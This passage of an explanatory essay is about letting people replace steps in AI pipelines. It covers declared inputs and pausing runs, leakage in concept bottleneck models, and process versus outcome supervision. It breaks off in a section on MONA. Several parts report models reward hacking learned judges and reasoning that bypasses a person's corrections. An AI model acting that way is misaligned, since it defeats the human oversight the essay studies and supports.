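A model and an employee doing the same step must receive the same information, though the model may get it as a block of code and the employee as a table. The screen should hide the machine's answer so that she produces her own. She can't forget what she already knows about a customer, but the form can include a question about whether she used anything that wasn't on the screen. If employees often say yes, the designer should add that information to the declared input so that the machine receives it too.

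This rule matters most when comparing the person with the machine. When real money is at stake, an employee can investigate a suspicious order further, as long as the log records it and nobody later counts the resulting difference as the machine's mistake.

### Do agents need the full history?

Many engineers would object that short, declared inputs make agents worse. Yan, who works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued this in June 2025 with the example of copying the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves the wrong way, and a third has to combine them. Giving the first two subagents the original request may not help, because its meaning can depend on the earlier conversation and on what the main agent has found since. Even with all of this context, two agents working at the same time can choose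 clashing visual styles.

Yan concluded that agents should share full traces (complete records of what each agent read and did) and that a single agent with one continuous history is usually the safest design.

The next day, Anthropic published its account of the research system, whose subagents each have a separate history. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Anthropic wrote that such systems are a bad fit for work where every agent needs the same context, and that most coding is less suitable than research. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argued that the two companies largely agreed, because agents that mainly read are easier to combine than agents that write.

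Both companies later became more specific about when agents should share context. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition's code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan thinks it works better this way because it checks what the coding agent assumed and because its input is short, since models make worse decisions as their input grows. But Cognition still recommends copying over the whole history when a cheaper model calls a stronger one for advice, and it lets only one agent make changes.

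Anthropic's later guide compares a badly divided system to a game of telephone, in which each handoff loses information. Anthropic therefore advises developers to split work only where the context can be truly isolated. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, but a separate agent can run them, because running them doesn't require the context from writing the feature.

In *pAI/MSc*, the scaffold for machine-learning theory research, the mathematical and experimental agents at first shared their context early. Their results matched better, but both tracks had the same blind spots, which weakened the work. The scaffold now gives both tracks the same list of claims to establish and lets them exchange results only at set points.

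All of this comes more from engineering experience than from controlled studies, and it concerns how well agents perform, not whether people can replace them. But it is a strong argument against dividing a task in the wrong place. If an agent needs three hours of history to do a step well, a person taking over that step would need to read it too, and almost nobody will. The designer should then merge the step with its neighbours or shorten the history.

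Yan's first essay suggests shortening the history by having a model compress it into key details, events and decisions, though Yan warns that this is hard to get right. Compression also helps when steps are replaceable, because a one-page record of decisions can be a declared input that a person reads and corrects. In the Flappy Bird project, the record might include the visual style and the size of the bird. After a swap, the program has to rewrite any part of the record that came from the replaced output, or the record will pass the old decision to later steps.

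### Pausing a run

With a suitable interface, the program can hand any step to a person as follows:

1. Save every output so far, the version of each input, and which step comes next.
2. Pause before the step begins.
3. Show the person the step's declared input.
4. Take her output through a form with the same fields as the machine's output.
5. Check the form of what she entered, and return it to her if something is wrong.
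6. Resume at the next step, with her output in place of the machine's.
7. Log the input, the output, who produced it and when.

In the refund pipeline, the program can check that the amount is a number and doesn't exceed the price paid, but it can't check whether the employee applied the right rule. Similarly, *pAI/MSc* checks that files exist, that programs can read them and that some of their contents are consistent, but leaves people to judge scientific correctness.

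If an entry fails the check, the employee should fix it herself. A model that repairs it might change its meaning, and the entry would no longer be entirely hers. The program should also write every amount in the same format, whoever produced it, so that the difference between "60" and "60.00" can't affect the next step.

Anyone reading the log later can tell which results came from people. Cognition (2026) shows how a file viewer could use its Agent Trace records to distinguish code written by AI from code written by people. The shop's log should also record whether the employee saw the machine's amount before she entered her own. None of this belongs in the next step's input, because a model might treat an amount differently if told that a person chose it.

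#### Actions that no one can undo

The program should calculate a refund and pay it in separate steps, so that the run can pause between them, because it can discard a wrong amount but can't take back a payment. If the program crashes just after paying, it may have no record of the payment and try to pay again when it restarts. A common solution is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

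Where the code pauses also matters. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a function that pauses halfway starts again from its first line when the run resumes. If that function sends a customer an e-mail and then pauses for approval, the customer receives the e-mail twice.

If an employee notices after the payment that €50 should have been €60, she needs a separate procedure that pays the missing €10, not a rerun of the pipeline with €60. Some companies avoid this problem by limiting what the agent can do. In one case study in *Measuring Agents in Production*, the agent writes bug reports for engineers and can't change the live system.

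#### When nobody answers

A paused run also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody responds in time. The program could use the machine's output, ask someone else or stop. Using the machine's output is reasonable for a step that only gathers information, but a payment that requires a person should wait. If the program uses the machine's output, it has to record that in the log, or the shop will believe that people are checking refunds when nobody is.

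Most companies seem able to wait for a person to complete a step. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the agent could work in the background, and some processed requests hourly or overnight. The other five, including voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation, needed to respond in real time. But a slow person can also delay other steps. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system waits for a whole group of subagents before it continues, so a person replacing one of them would delay the rest of the run.

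#### When the world changes during the pause

Suppose the employee goes home before entering an amount, and a colleague refunds the same customer by phone. In the morning she enters €60, which is correct according to the saved input, but the customer has already been refunded. Before resuming, the program should compare each saved input with its current version. If something relevant has changed, it should show her the change and ask again. Silently giving the new information to later steps would be worse, because they would use it alongside an answer based on the old information.

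Some facts should stay fixed while a run is paused. If a customer asks for a refund on day 29 and the employee answers on day 31, the pipeline should use the request date to check the 30-day limit.

The program's own outputs can also become stale. If the e-mail step has already written a draft when someone replaces the amount, the program must discard the draft and any other output or cache that depended on the old figure. To find them, it needs a record of which outputs each step used. *pAI/MSc* lists stale intermediate state among the causes of failures that can take hours to appear and take a lot of work to diagnose.

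The pipeline's code may change while a run is paused. Anthropic keeps the old and new versions of its research system running side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one, because an update could otherwise break agents in the middle of a task. A paused run needs the same protection, especially if the update renames a field that someone has just filled in.

### What existing tools allow

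LangGraph provides most of what is needed to let a person replace a step. A developer describes the agent as a graph of functions, called nodes, that read and update a shared state. LangGraph can save this state during a run, and a developer can write a value into it as though a particular node had produced it, then continue with the next node. The weakness is that every node can read the entire state unless the developer restricts access, so a later node can use information that the replaced node was supposed to settle.

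*pAI/MSc* stores its progress in named files, saves checkpoints and can resume at a chosen stage. Its reviewer stage produces an editable report and a separate verdict file, so a researcher should be able to write her own review for the later stages to use. But *pAI/MSc* also stores messages between agents, and she would have to make sure the machine's verdict doesn't reach later agents through them.

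*CURATE* (Cutler, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a LangGraph pipeline that builds scientific workflows from a plain-language description. It has nine stages and five points where the user must approve the result and can ask for changes. The user's role at these points is mostly approval, because a model interprets any requested changes and the pipeline goes back to redo the work.

The one exception is that a user can supply her own code for a part of the workflow at the beginning. If the code needs no changes, CURATE adds only what is needed to read and store data, then uses made-up data to check that the wrapped version gives the same results as the original. The user has then replaced the coding agent for that part, but she can't use the approval points to replace the data passing between two parts while the finished workflow runs.

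CURATE also shows how a bypass can arise in a tidy design. A single session of the coding agent writes all the functions in sequence, so it can retain the reasons an earlier function was written a certain way, as well as what the function does. If a person rewrote that function partway through, the session would still retain the agent's version.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a review screen for agents that normally run in a text-only terminal. Before an important action, the agent submits a proposal and waits. The user can approve it, edit it directly, delete parts or ask for a rewrite, and an e-mail goes out only after she confirms. This is much better than a yes-or-no question. However, she starts from the agent's draft, and her changes go back to the same agent, which retains its memory of everything it did before.

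AgentClick can also save a user's reasons for a change and apply them in later runs. In one demonstration, the user asked for a lighter style with emoji, and the agent wrote its next e-mail that way without being told. This is convenient, but one correction can also affect unrelated runs. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on three tasks and did not run a controlled user study.

Three other research tools give people more direct ways to step in. Cocoa lets a user and an agent work from a shared plan and assign each step to one or the other, which comes closest to letting a person replace a step. AGDebugger lets a developer go back to an earlier message between agents, edit or entirely replace it, and continue from there, although the agents still see the rest of the conversation. In Magentic-UI, the user can change the plan before the agent starts, approve risky actions and take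 control of the agent's web browser. When the user hands back the browser, the agent gets a changed web page instead of a declared output, as with the "Take Over" button in Manus.

Few companies seem to rely on ready-made tools in their finished products. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 17 of the 20 teams interviewed had built their own scaffold, so what a person can replace depends mostly on what those teams chose to build. The survey covered 86 systems in use or in pilot tests between July and October 2025. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported runs of fewer than ten steps, and 47% reported fewer than five. Current figures may be quite different, because respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks and agents have become more capable.

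Runs this short give people frequent chances to replace a step, but companies often use these chances only for approval. For example, one team's agent recommends how to fix a problem in a live computer system, and an engineer decides whether to apply the fix.

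## Concept bottlenecks and the choice to train parts separately or together

A person can fill in every field of a form correctly and still get a bad result if the next step has learned to use those fields in an undocumented way. Researchers have studied this problem closely in concept bottleneck models, which have only two steps. This makes it practical to train the same pair in several ways, replace the first step's output with the correct values, and measure how the answer changes.

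### Grading a knee x-ray

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 36,369 knee x-rays from patients at risk of osteoarthritis. Radiologists had graded the severity of the disease from 0 to 3 and rated ten features that help determine the grade, such as bone spurs, calcification and a narrowed joint space.

As in the earlier bird example, the model computes its answer as y = f(g(x)). The function g predicts the ten ratings from an x-ray x, and f, a much smaller network, turns those ratings into a grade. A developer can make such a model from an ordinary image network by resizing one layer to ten units and training each unit to match one rating.

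Suppose g predicts a bone spur, but a radiologist sees that it is only a flaw in the image. She changes that value to "no spur" and leaves the other nine unchanged, and f computes a new grade.

Her correction works because f receives only the ten numbers. If f also received the x-ray, it could still count the flaw as a spur, whatever she entered.

In another common design, a network predicts the concepts and the answer side by side. Changing a concept then doesn't change the answer, because the network doesn't use the concepts to predict it.

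Adding concepts to a finished network doesn't work well either. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the x-rays and then searched its internal values for simple combinations that matched the ten ratings. The average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate match, a radiologist would not know which internal values to change to remove only the spur.

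### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example has an input x, the true concepts c and the true answer y. Let L_C measure the error in the predicted concepts, added up over all of them, and L_Y the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes, each of which minimises these errors over the training examples:

| Scheme | Training g minimises | Training f minimises |
|---|---|---|
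| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum, at the same time |

With independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use. With sequential training, f learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training also adjusts g's concept predictions to improve f's output, which makes it a form of end-to-end training with an extra loss term that helps the intermediate concepts keep their intended meaning.

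The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes wrong concepts. At zero, there is no penalty, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows, the concept error dominates and joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for a second task, identifying birds.

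The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. These were the errors in 2020, with no human corrections:

| Scheme | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

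On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate, and the differences between the training schemes were small compared with the variation between runs. On the birds, training the parts separately gave an error more than six percentage points higher than an ordinary network's, and joint training avoided most of that increase.

The bottleneck also helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%.

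These figures are best compared only with each other. Independent training gave 76% accuracy on birds in this experiment, but 70% in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and about 64% in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026). These differences between papers are larger than most of the differences between training schemes. The accuracy lost by using a bottleneck also depends on the model it is compared with. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests, a network without concepts reached 91.9%, and the best bottleneck model reached 77.8%.

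### The best scheme changes once people make corrections

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones from the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

Without corrections, independent training was slightly worse than the other schemes, but it was the best once all ten concepts were correct. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), the independently trained model had an error of 0.44 using its own predicted concepts and 0.16 using the true ones.

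Independent training does well here because f learns from the same kind of input that a radiologist provides. Under the other schemes, f learns from g's predictions. If g usually underestimates the narrowing of a joint, f learns to compensate, and then overcompensates when the radiologist enters the true value. This is the same problem as the refund agent's tax fix, except that f learns its correction in training without anyone deciding to add it.

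If λ is too small in joint training, correcting the model's concepts can make its predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

On the bird data, corrections again helped the independent model most, which may be partly due to the form of the interface. In the sequential and joint models, f received a raw score for each concept. A standard formula converts these scores to probabilities, but no finite score gives a probability of exactly 1, so a person's plain "yes" has no exact equivalent. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". When they trained a joint model to pass probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

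The accuracy of the concepts and the answers isn't enough to predict how well corrections will work. Koh and colleagues found that replacing f with a simpler, linear model made corrections on the x-rays less effective, although both accuracies had been similar beforehand. They could not explain why. Designers should therefore test corrections directly, on cases not used in training.

Real experts make mistakes, so they would probably help less than these simulated ones. Corrections were especially informative in the bird experiment because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concepts. A complete set of corrections was therefore nearly enough to identify the species.

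### How a probability can say more than yes or no

Corrections can also go wrong because of leakage. Imagine 100 knees and a single concept, whether there is a bone spur:

| Knees | True concept | True severity | Output of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No spur | Mild | 0.1 |
| 25 | Spur | Mild | 0.7 |
| 25 | Spur | Severe | 0.9 |

If a radiologist counts any output above 0.5 as a spur, g is right about every knee. If f received only whether each knee had a spur, it could get at most 75 of the 100 right, because half of the knees with spurs are mild and half are severe. But g's output, which is supposed to be the probability of a spur, also reveals the severity, so f can get all 100 right by calling a knee severe when the output is above 0.8.

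Suppose g misses a spur in a new knee with mild disease and outputs 0.1. The model correctly answers "mild". The radiologist notices the spur and enters 1, and the answer changes to "severe". She was right about the spur, but she didn't know that a high number also meant severe disease in the model.

Joint training encourages this leak. Suppose we measure both errors with log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If g output 0.9 for every spur, f could only give even odds on those 50 knees, which would add 0.35 to its average loss over all 100 knees. Lowering the output to 0.7 for the 25 mild spurs removes nearly all of that loss and raises the average concept loss by only 0.06. The leak therefore reduces the total loss whenever λ is below about 5.5.

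Raising λ doesn't necessarily stop it, because outputs of 0.90 and 0.88 would carry the same information for less than a tenth of the penalty, if f were sensitive enough to distinguish them.

Passing only "yes" or "no" for each concept would prevent the next step from distinguishing a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.9, but it can reduce accuracy. In Galliamov and colleagues' bird classification tests, jointly trained models reached 70.8% accuracy when they passed probabilities and 65.0% when they passed yes-or-no concepts.

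### How researchers found the leaks

Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray models with one concept at a time. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor that received the true rating had an error of 0.80. A jointly trained model that could pass only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 achieved with all ten, so the number it passed must have carried much more information than its label.

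With a single concept, independent and sequential models did about as badly as the true rating did. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training caused the leakage, because nothing pushes g to encode information about the answer when it is trained without the answer.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this was too optimistic. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concepts were therefore always "no", so no model could use them to do better than 50%. They trained g first, without the task, and then trained f on g's probabilities. The resulting model was right 69% of the time.

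Since g had never been shown a 4 or a 5, its probabilities varied with the general shape of the digit instead, and f learned to use that variation. The same could happen with the knees. Spurs in mild cases might be smaller and fainter, so g would give them lower probabilities even though its training doesn't reward revealing severity. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* still describes sequential training as a "zero-leakage protocol", which is true only in the sense that the training doesn't reward leakage from g.

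There is some disagreement about whether models with yes-or-no concepts can leak. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) say that such models can't leak, by definition, if they are independently trained. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits.

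Yes-or-no concepts can also leak through mistakes. If g wrongly output "no spur" for all 25 mild knees with spurs, "yes" would mean "severe". A designer would notice this in a single concept, because g would classify only 75 knees correctly. The pattern would be much harder to notice if it were spread across a few mistakes on each of 112 concepts.

#### Measuring a leak

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y to somebody who already knows the true concepts c:

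I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. In the knee example, the true concept leaves no uncertainty about the 50 knees without a spur and one bit about each of the others, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits on average. Adding g's output removes this remaining uncertainty, so the leak is 0.5 bits per knee.

For a real model, Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. If the second does better, the predicted concepts contain information about the answer that the true concepts don't. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leak, although some were negative, which a real leak can't be.

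This method could also work on the refund agent. The shop would need a sample of orders from which both a clerk and the machine had extracted the facts. If the machine's version helps predict the correct refund even when the clerk's version is available, either the machine's wording conveys information beyond the declared facts or the clerk makes mistakes.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer match, then retrains the model. A model that relied only on the meaning of its concepts would then have to guess, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. Because the test requires retraining, it measures how much a design can leak, not how much a particular finished model does.

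### Closing the bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards each number for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a number could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

To fix this, they predict each number from the true concept alone and penalise g for any difference between its output and that prediction. In the knee example, this would push g's outputs for mild and severe knees with spurs towards the same value.

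One test asked models to identify the shape of simple objects in pictures, using concepts that covered most of the objects' other properties. Since these properties are little help in predicting shape, a model with a real bottleneck should do badly. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, and the model with the strictest penalty only 24.9%. Nearly all of the ordinary model's success came from information that the bottleneck should have blocked.

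Accuracy fell less on the birds, from 77.6% to 73.5% under the strictest penalty and not at all under the mildest. But the penalties were also less effective on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the ordinary model's outputs removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about attributes that were not among the concepts. The strictest penalty reduced this only to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all such information is hard when images vary a lot.

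Corrections generally worked better with the penalty. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, correcting several concepts could even increase the error.

In February 2026, Galliamov and colleagues proposed a different objective, which penalizes the total information that the concepts carry about the image and rewards information about the answer. On the birds, the jointly trained model with probabilities improved from 70.8% to 72.7%. One leakage score, which measures how much information a concept's output carries about other concepts, fell from 4.69 to 2.01. Another, which measures leaks spread across the whole set of concepts, fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. On a set of animal photographs, some models improved slightly and others got slightly worse.

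One remedy lowers accuracy while the other often raises it, probably because they treat information beyond the concept differently. Almudévar and colleagues penalise all of it, including information that helps with the answer. Galliamov and colleagues reward the information that helps, so their method can remove noise and leave some useful leaks in place. This is good for accuracy but less reassuring for someone replacing the step, because f is most likely to depend on the useful leaks.

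### The case for letting some information through

A bottleneck is a poor idea if the concepts don't contain enough information to answer the question. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy. Its concepts describe the tumour, such as how aggressive it looks under the microscope, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training may then encode signs of spread in the numbers for the tumour. A doctor who corrects one of those numbers could change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to her correction.

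For Parisini and colleagues, this is a reason to prevent leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list everything relevant in advance. A model without leakage will then be inaccurate, and people won't use it. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather let the missing information through in a way that ensures corrections still work.

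Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign and gives two conditions for it. The first is sufficiency. If R is the extra information that passes alongside the concepts, then

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

so R contains everything in the input X that helps to predict the answer Y and isn't already in the true concepts C. The second is localisation, which means that whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the output that a person changes when she corrects that concept. A correction then replaces the right information and doesn't erase the rest.

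To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model was right 47.61% of the time. A model with the same concepts and 500 extra, unlabelled numbers was right 73.31% of the time, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as the first model. Correcting its concept predictions raised its accuracy further.

The leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that mattered most in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independently trained models shared.

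This depended on a training penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts were correct. Without that penalty, the leaky model shared only about two of the five inputs with the independent one, and several kinds of leaky model gained almost nothing from corrections.

These results show that leakage does not always ruin corrections, but they are weaker evidence that a designer can rely on extra numbers not to interfere with the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues had given a jointly trained model a spare output meant to capture a missing concept, but it did so inconsistently and sometimes captured parts of the declared concepts instead. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that a correct replacement can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

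A person correcting a concept also has less control than one who can replace the whole step. A birdwatcher can correct any of the 22 concepts, but she can't write the 500 unlabelled numbers, so she can't do the step without g. This may be acceptable if g always runs and people only fix occasional mistakes, but not if a person has to take over when g fails or redo the step from scratch to check it.

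When people know which concept is missing, they can add it to the model. The designer of the cancer model could add "the cancer has spread" as a concept and let a doctor fill it in from a body scan. The recommendation would then depend on a value she can see and change, and the model would be less likely to encode that information in the numbers for the tumour.

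## Training each reasoning step on human judgement

The x-ray models had a fixed list of ten ratings to learn, and radiologists had supplied the correct value for each. A language model that reasons in writing has no such list, because its steps are sentences that vary between problems, and one problem can have many good solutions. To train the steps as well as the answer, people have to write good steps for the model to imitate or judge the steps it writes.

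### How judgements become a reward

Training on judgements usually takes four stages:

1. A language model writes several solutions to each problem, one step per line.
2. People read the solutions and label each step as correct or incorrect.
3. A second language model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict those labels, so that it can score steps nobody has read.
4. The developer uses the scores to pick the best of many solutions, or to train the model that writes them.

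Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with human-written solutions. Raters saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning that it contained a false statement or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

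For comparison, Uesato and colleagues trained another reward model on outcomes. It also scores every step, but its labels show only whether the final answer was correct, so nobody has to read the steps.

The language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system ranked them by adding up the scores of those that reached the same answer. If three solutions that give 12 score 0.5 each and one that gives 24 scores 0.9, 12 wins with a total of 1.5, and the system shows the best-scoring solution that ends in 12.

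During training, the language model wrote 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one with the highest score. It then learned to imitate the solutions built this way, and the cycle repeated.

### Right answers from wrong steps

One GSM8K problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

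Uesato and colleagues therefore measured two error rates: the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one bad step.

| How the model learned to write solutions | How the system chose among 96 of them | Wrong final answers | Bad steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
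| Imitating human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers only | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on step scores | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

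The kind of supervision made little difference to the accuracy of the answers. Supervising only the answers took one to four tokens of human-written text per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. The kind of supervision made a larger difference to the reasoning, although these figures are noisy because raters often disagreed. For the model in the first row, the share of solutions with bad steps was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

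Surprisingly, the reward model trained on outcomes agreed with people's step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in fields other than mathematics, where a wrong step is more likely to lead to a good result, as when the refund agent's two tax mistakes cancelled out.

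In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the same approach on MATH, a much harder set of problems, and collected 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as the earlier study. They found that carefully choosing which solutions people labelled made the labels considerably more useful. This time, supervising steps also led to clearly better final answers than supervising outcomes, and the best system solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. The harder problems or the additional labels might explain the gap, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

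OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also presented process supervision as a safety benefit, because it trains a model to produce reasoning that is "endorsed by humans". But a person who has to take over a step must be able to carry it out as well as endorse it.

### Showing a step and rating a step

Ought counts both demonstrations and feedback as process supervision, but only a demonstration proves that at least one person could do the step. A rating proves only that somebody recognised a good step. In the GSM8K experiment it proved even less, because the raters had a correct solution in front of them, which someone taking over the step would not have.

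Training on demonstrations also prepares the rest of the pipeline for a person to replace a step. A model that imitates human-written solutions learns to write the fourth step after three steps by a person, so its training already includes the kind of input a person would give it. Independent training made corrections to the x-ray models work well for the same reason. A model trained on its own best-scoring steps learns to continue from those instead. It may handle a person's step just as well if both are in ordinary language, but Uesato and colleagues measured errors and did not test any replacements.

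A demonstration can include the intermediate steps as well as the result. *Process Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes a method called procedural cloning. In its maze example, the training data record each stage of the expert's search as well as the final move, and the model learns to generate those stages before it moves. The expert here is a search algorithm, though, so the data don't show what a person could do. A demonstration is evidence that a person could replace a step only when a person gives it under the conditions in which someone would later take over.

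Both methods need people who understand the task in detail. Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can measure a computer chip's power consumption and area, but only an expert in chip layout can judge or demonstrate the individual design decisions.

Neither method guarantees that the model relies on the steps it writes, because most of the reasoning may happen inside the network. A model that writes a whole solution in one go can also reread the original problem at every step, and so bypass any correction a person makes.

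### Why developers turned to final answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without any step labels. The model tried many solutions and became more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran code against test cases. The only other reward at this stage was for using the right format.

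During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A later version, which also had other kinds of training, solved 97.3% of MATH-500, a set of problems from Lightman and colleagues' work. DeepSeek started from a newer model, so the training method doesn't fully explain that score, but the result made step labels look unnecessary for problems with checkable answers.

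DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models and reported three difficulties. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels might not be good enough and human labels were too slow to collect on a large scale. Finally, the model in training learned *reward hacking*, earning high scores in ways the developers did not want, so they would have had to keep retraining the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these reward models ranked finished solutions well and helped guide a search, but that their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation.

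A pipeline mostly removes the difficulty of defining a step, because the designer has already written down where each step begins and ends. Steps are also easier to judge if the designer has made sure that a person can do each one in ten minutes, but reward hacking is still a risk.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds another reason for DeepSeek's choice, saying that rewards for each step might have stopped the model from learning to notice and correct its own mistakes. In the GSM8K labels, for example, every step after the first major mistake counted as incorrect, so if a model later noticed and fixed its mistake, the fix would also have been labelled incorrect. The guide says outcome rewards succeeded mainly because programs can check answers in mathematics and code, and suggests that these rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

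#### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers still work on step-level rewards, but many of the labels no longer come from people. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how researchers automated the labelling to scale it up. A model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the final answer is correct. The label measures how useful the step is to the model, so a step that no person would write, or even understand, could still score well.

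Human labelling is even harder for agents' actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. The paper avoids learned judges by having each operation declare the types of its input and output, and having a program check every result against that declaration. This fits well with declared interfaces, and a model can't get the wrong type accepted by producing persuasive text. But someone still has to judge whether an amount that passes the check is correct.

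Learned judges remain unreliable when a model is trained to maximise their scores. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that they help identify which steps deserve credit, but that models exploit the judges' systematic flaws. It uses a verifier to control when step rewards count. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step-level reward models typically did not generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

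Most of this research concerns formal reasoning, but some covers tasks closer to everyday work. *PRO-Step* trains a judge for systems that look up documents. The judge checks whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for biology laboratory protocols, with a model that judges each step, identifies the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. Judging each step is useful to an overseer because a protocol step is already an instruction that a person can read and rewrite.

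### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Good ratings for every step don't prevent reward hacking if an early step can also earn credit for what happens later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current action, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An early action can therefore pay off by making later rewards easier to get, whether or not anyone would approve.

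Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model learns to maximise only

r + a,

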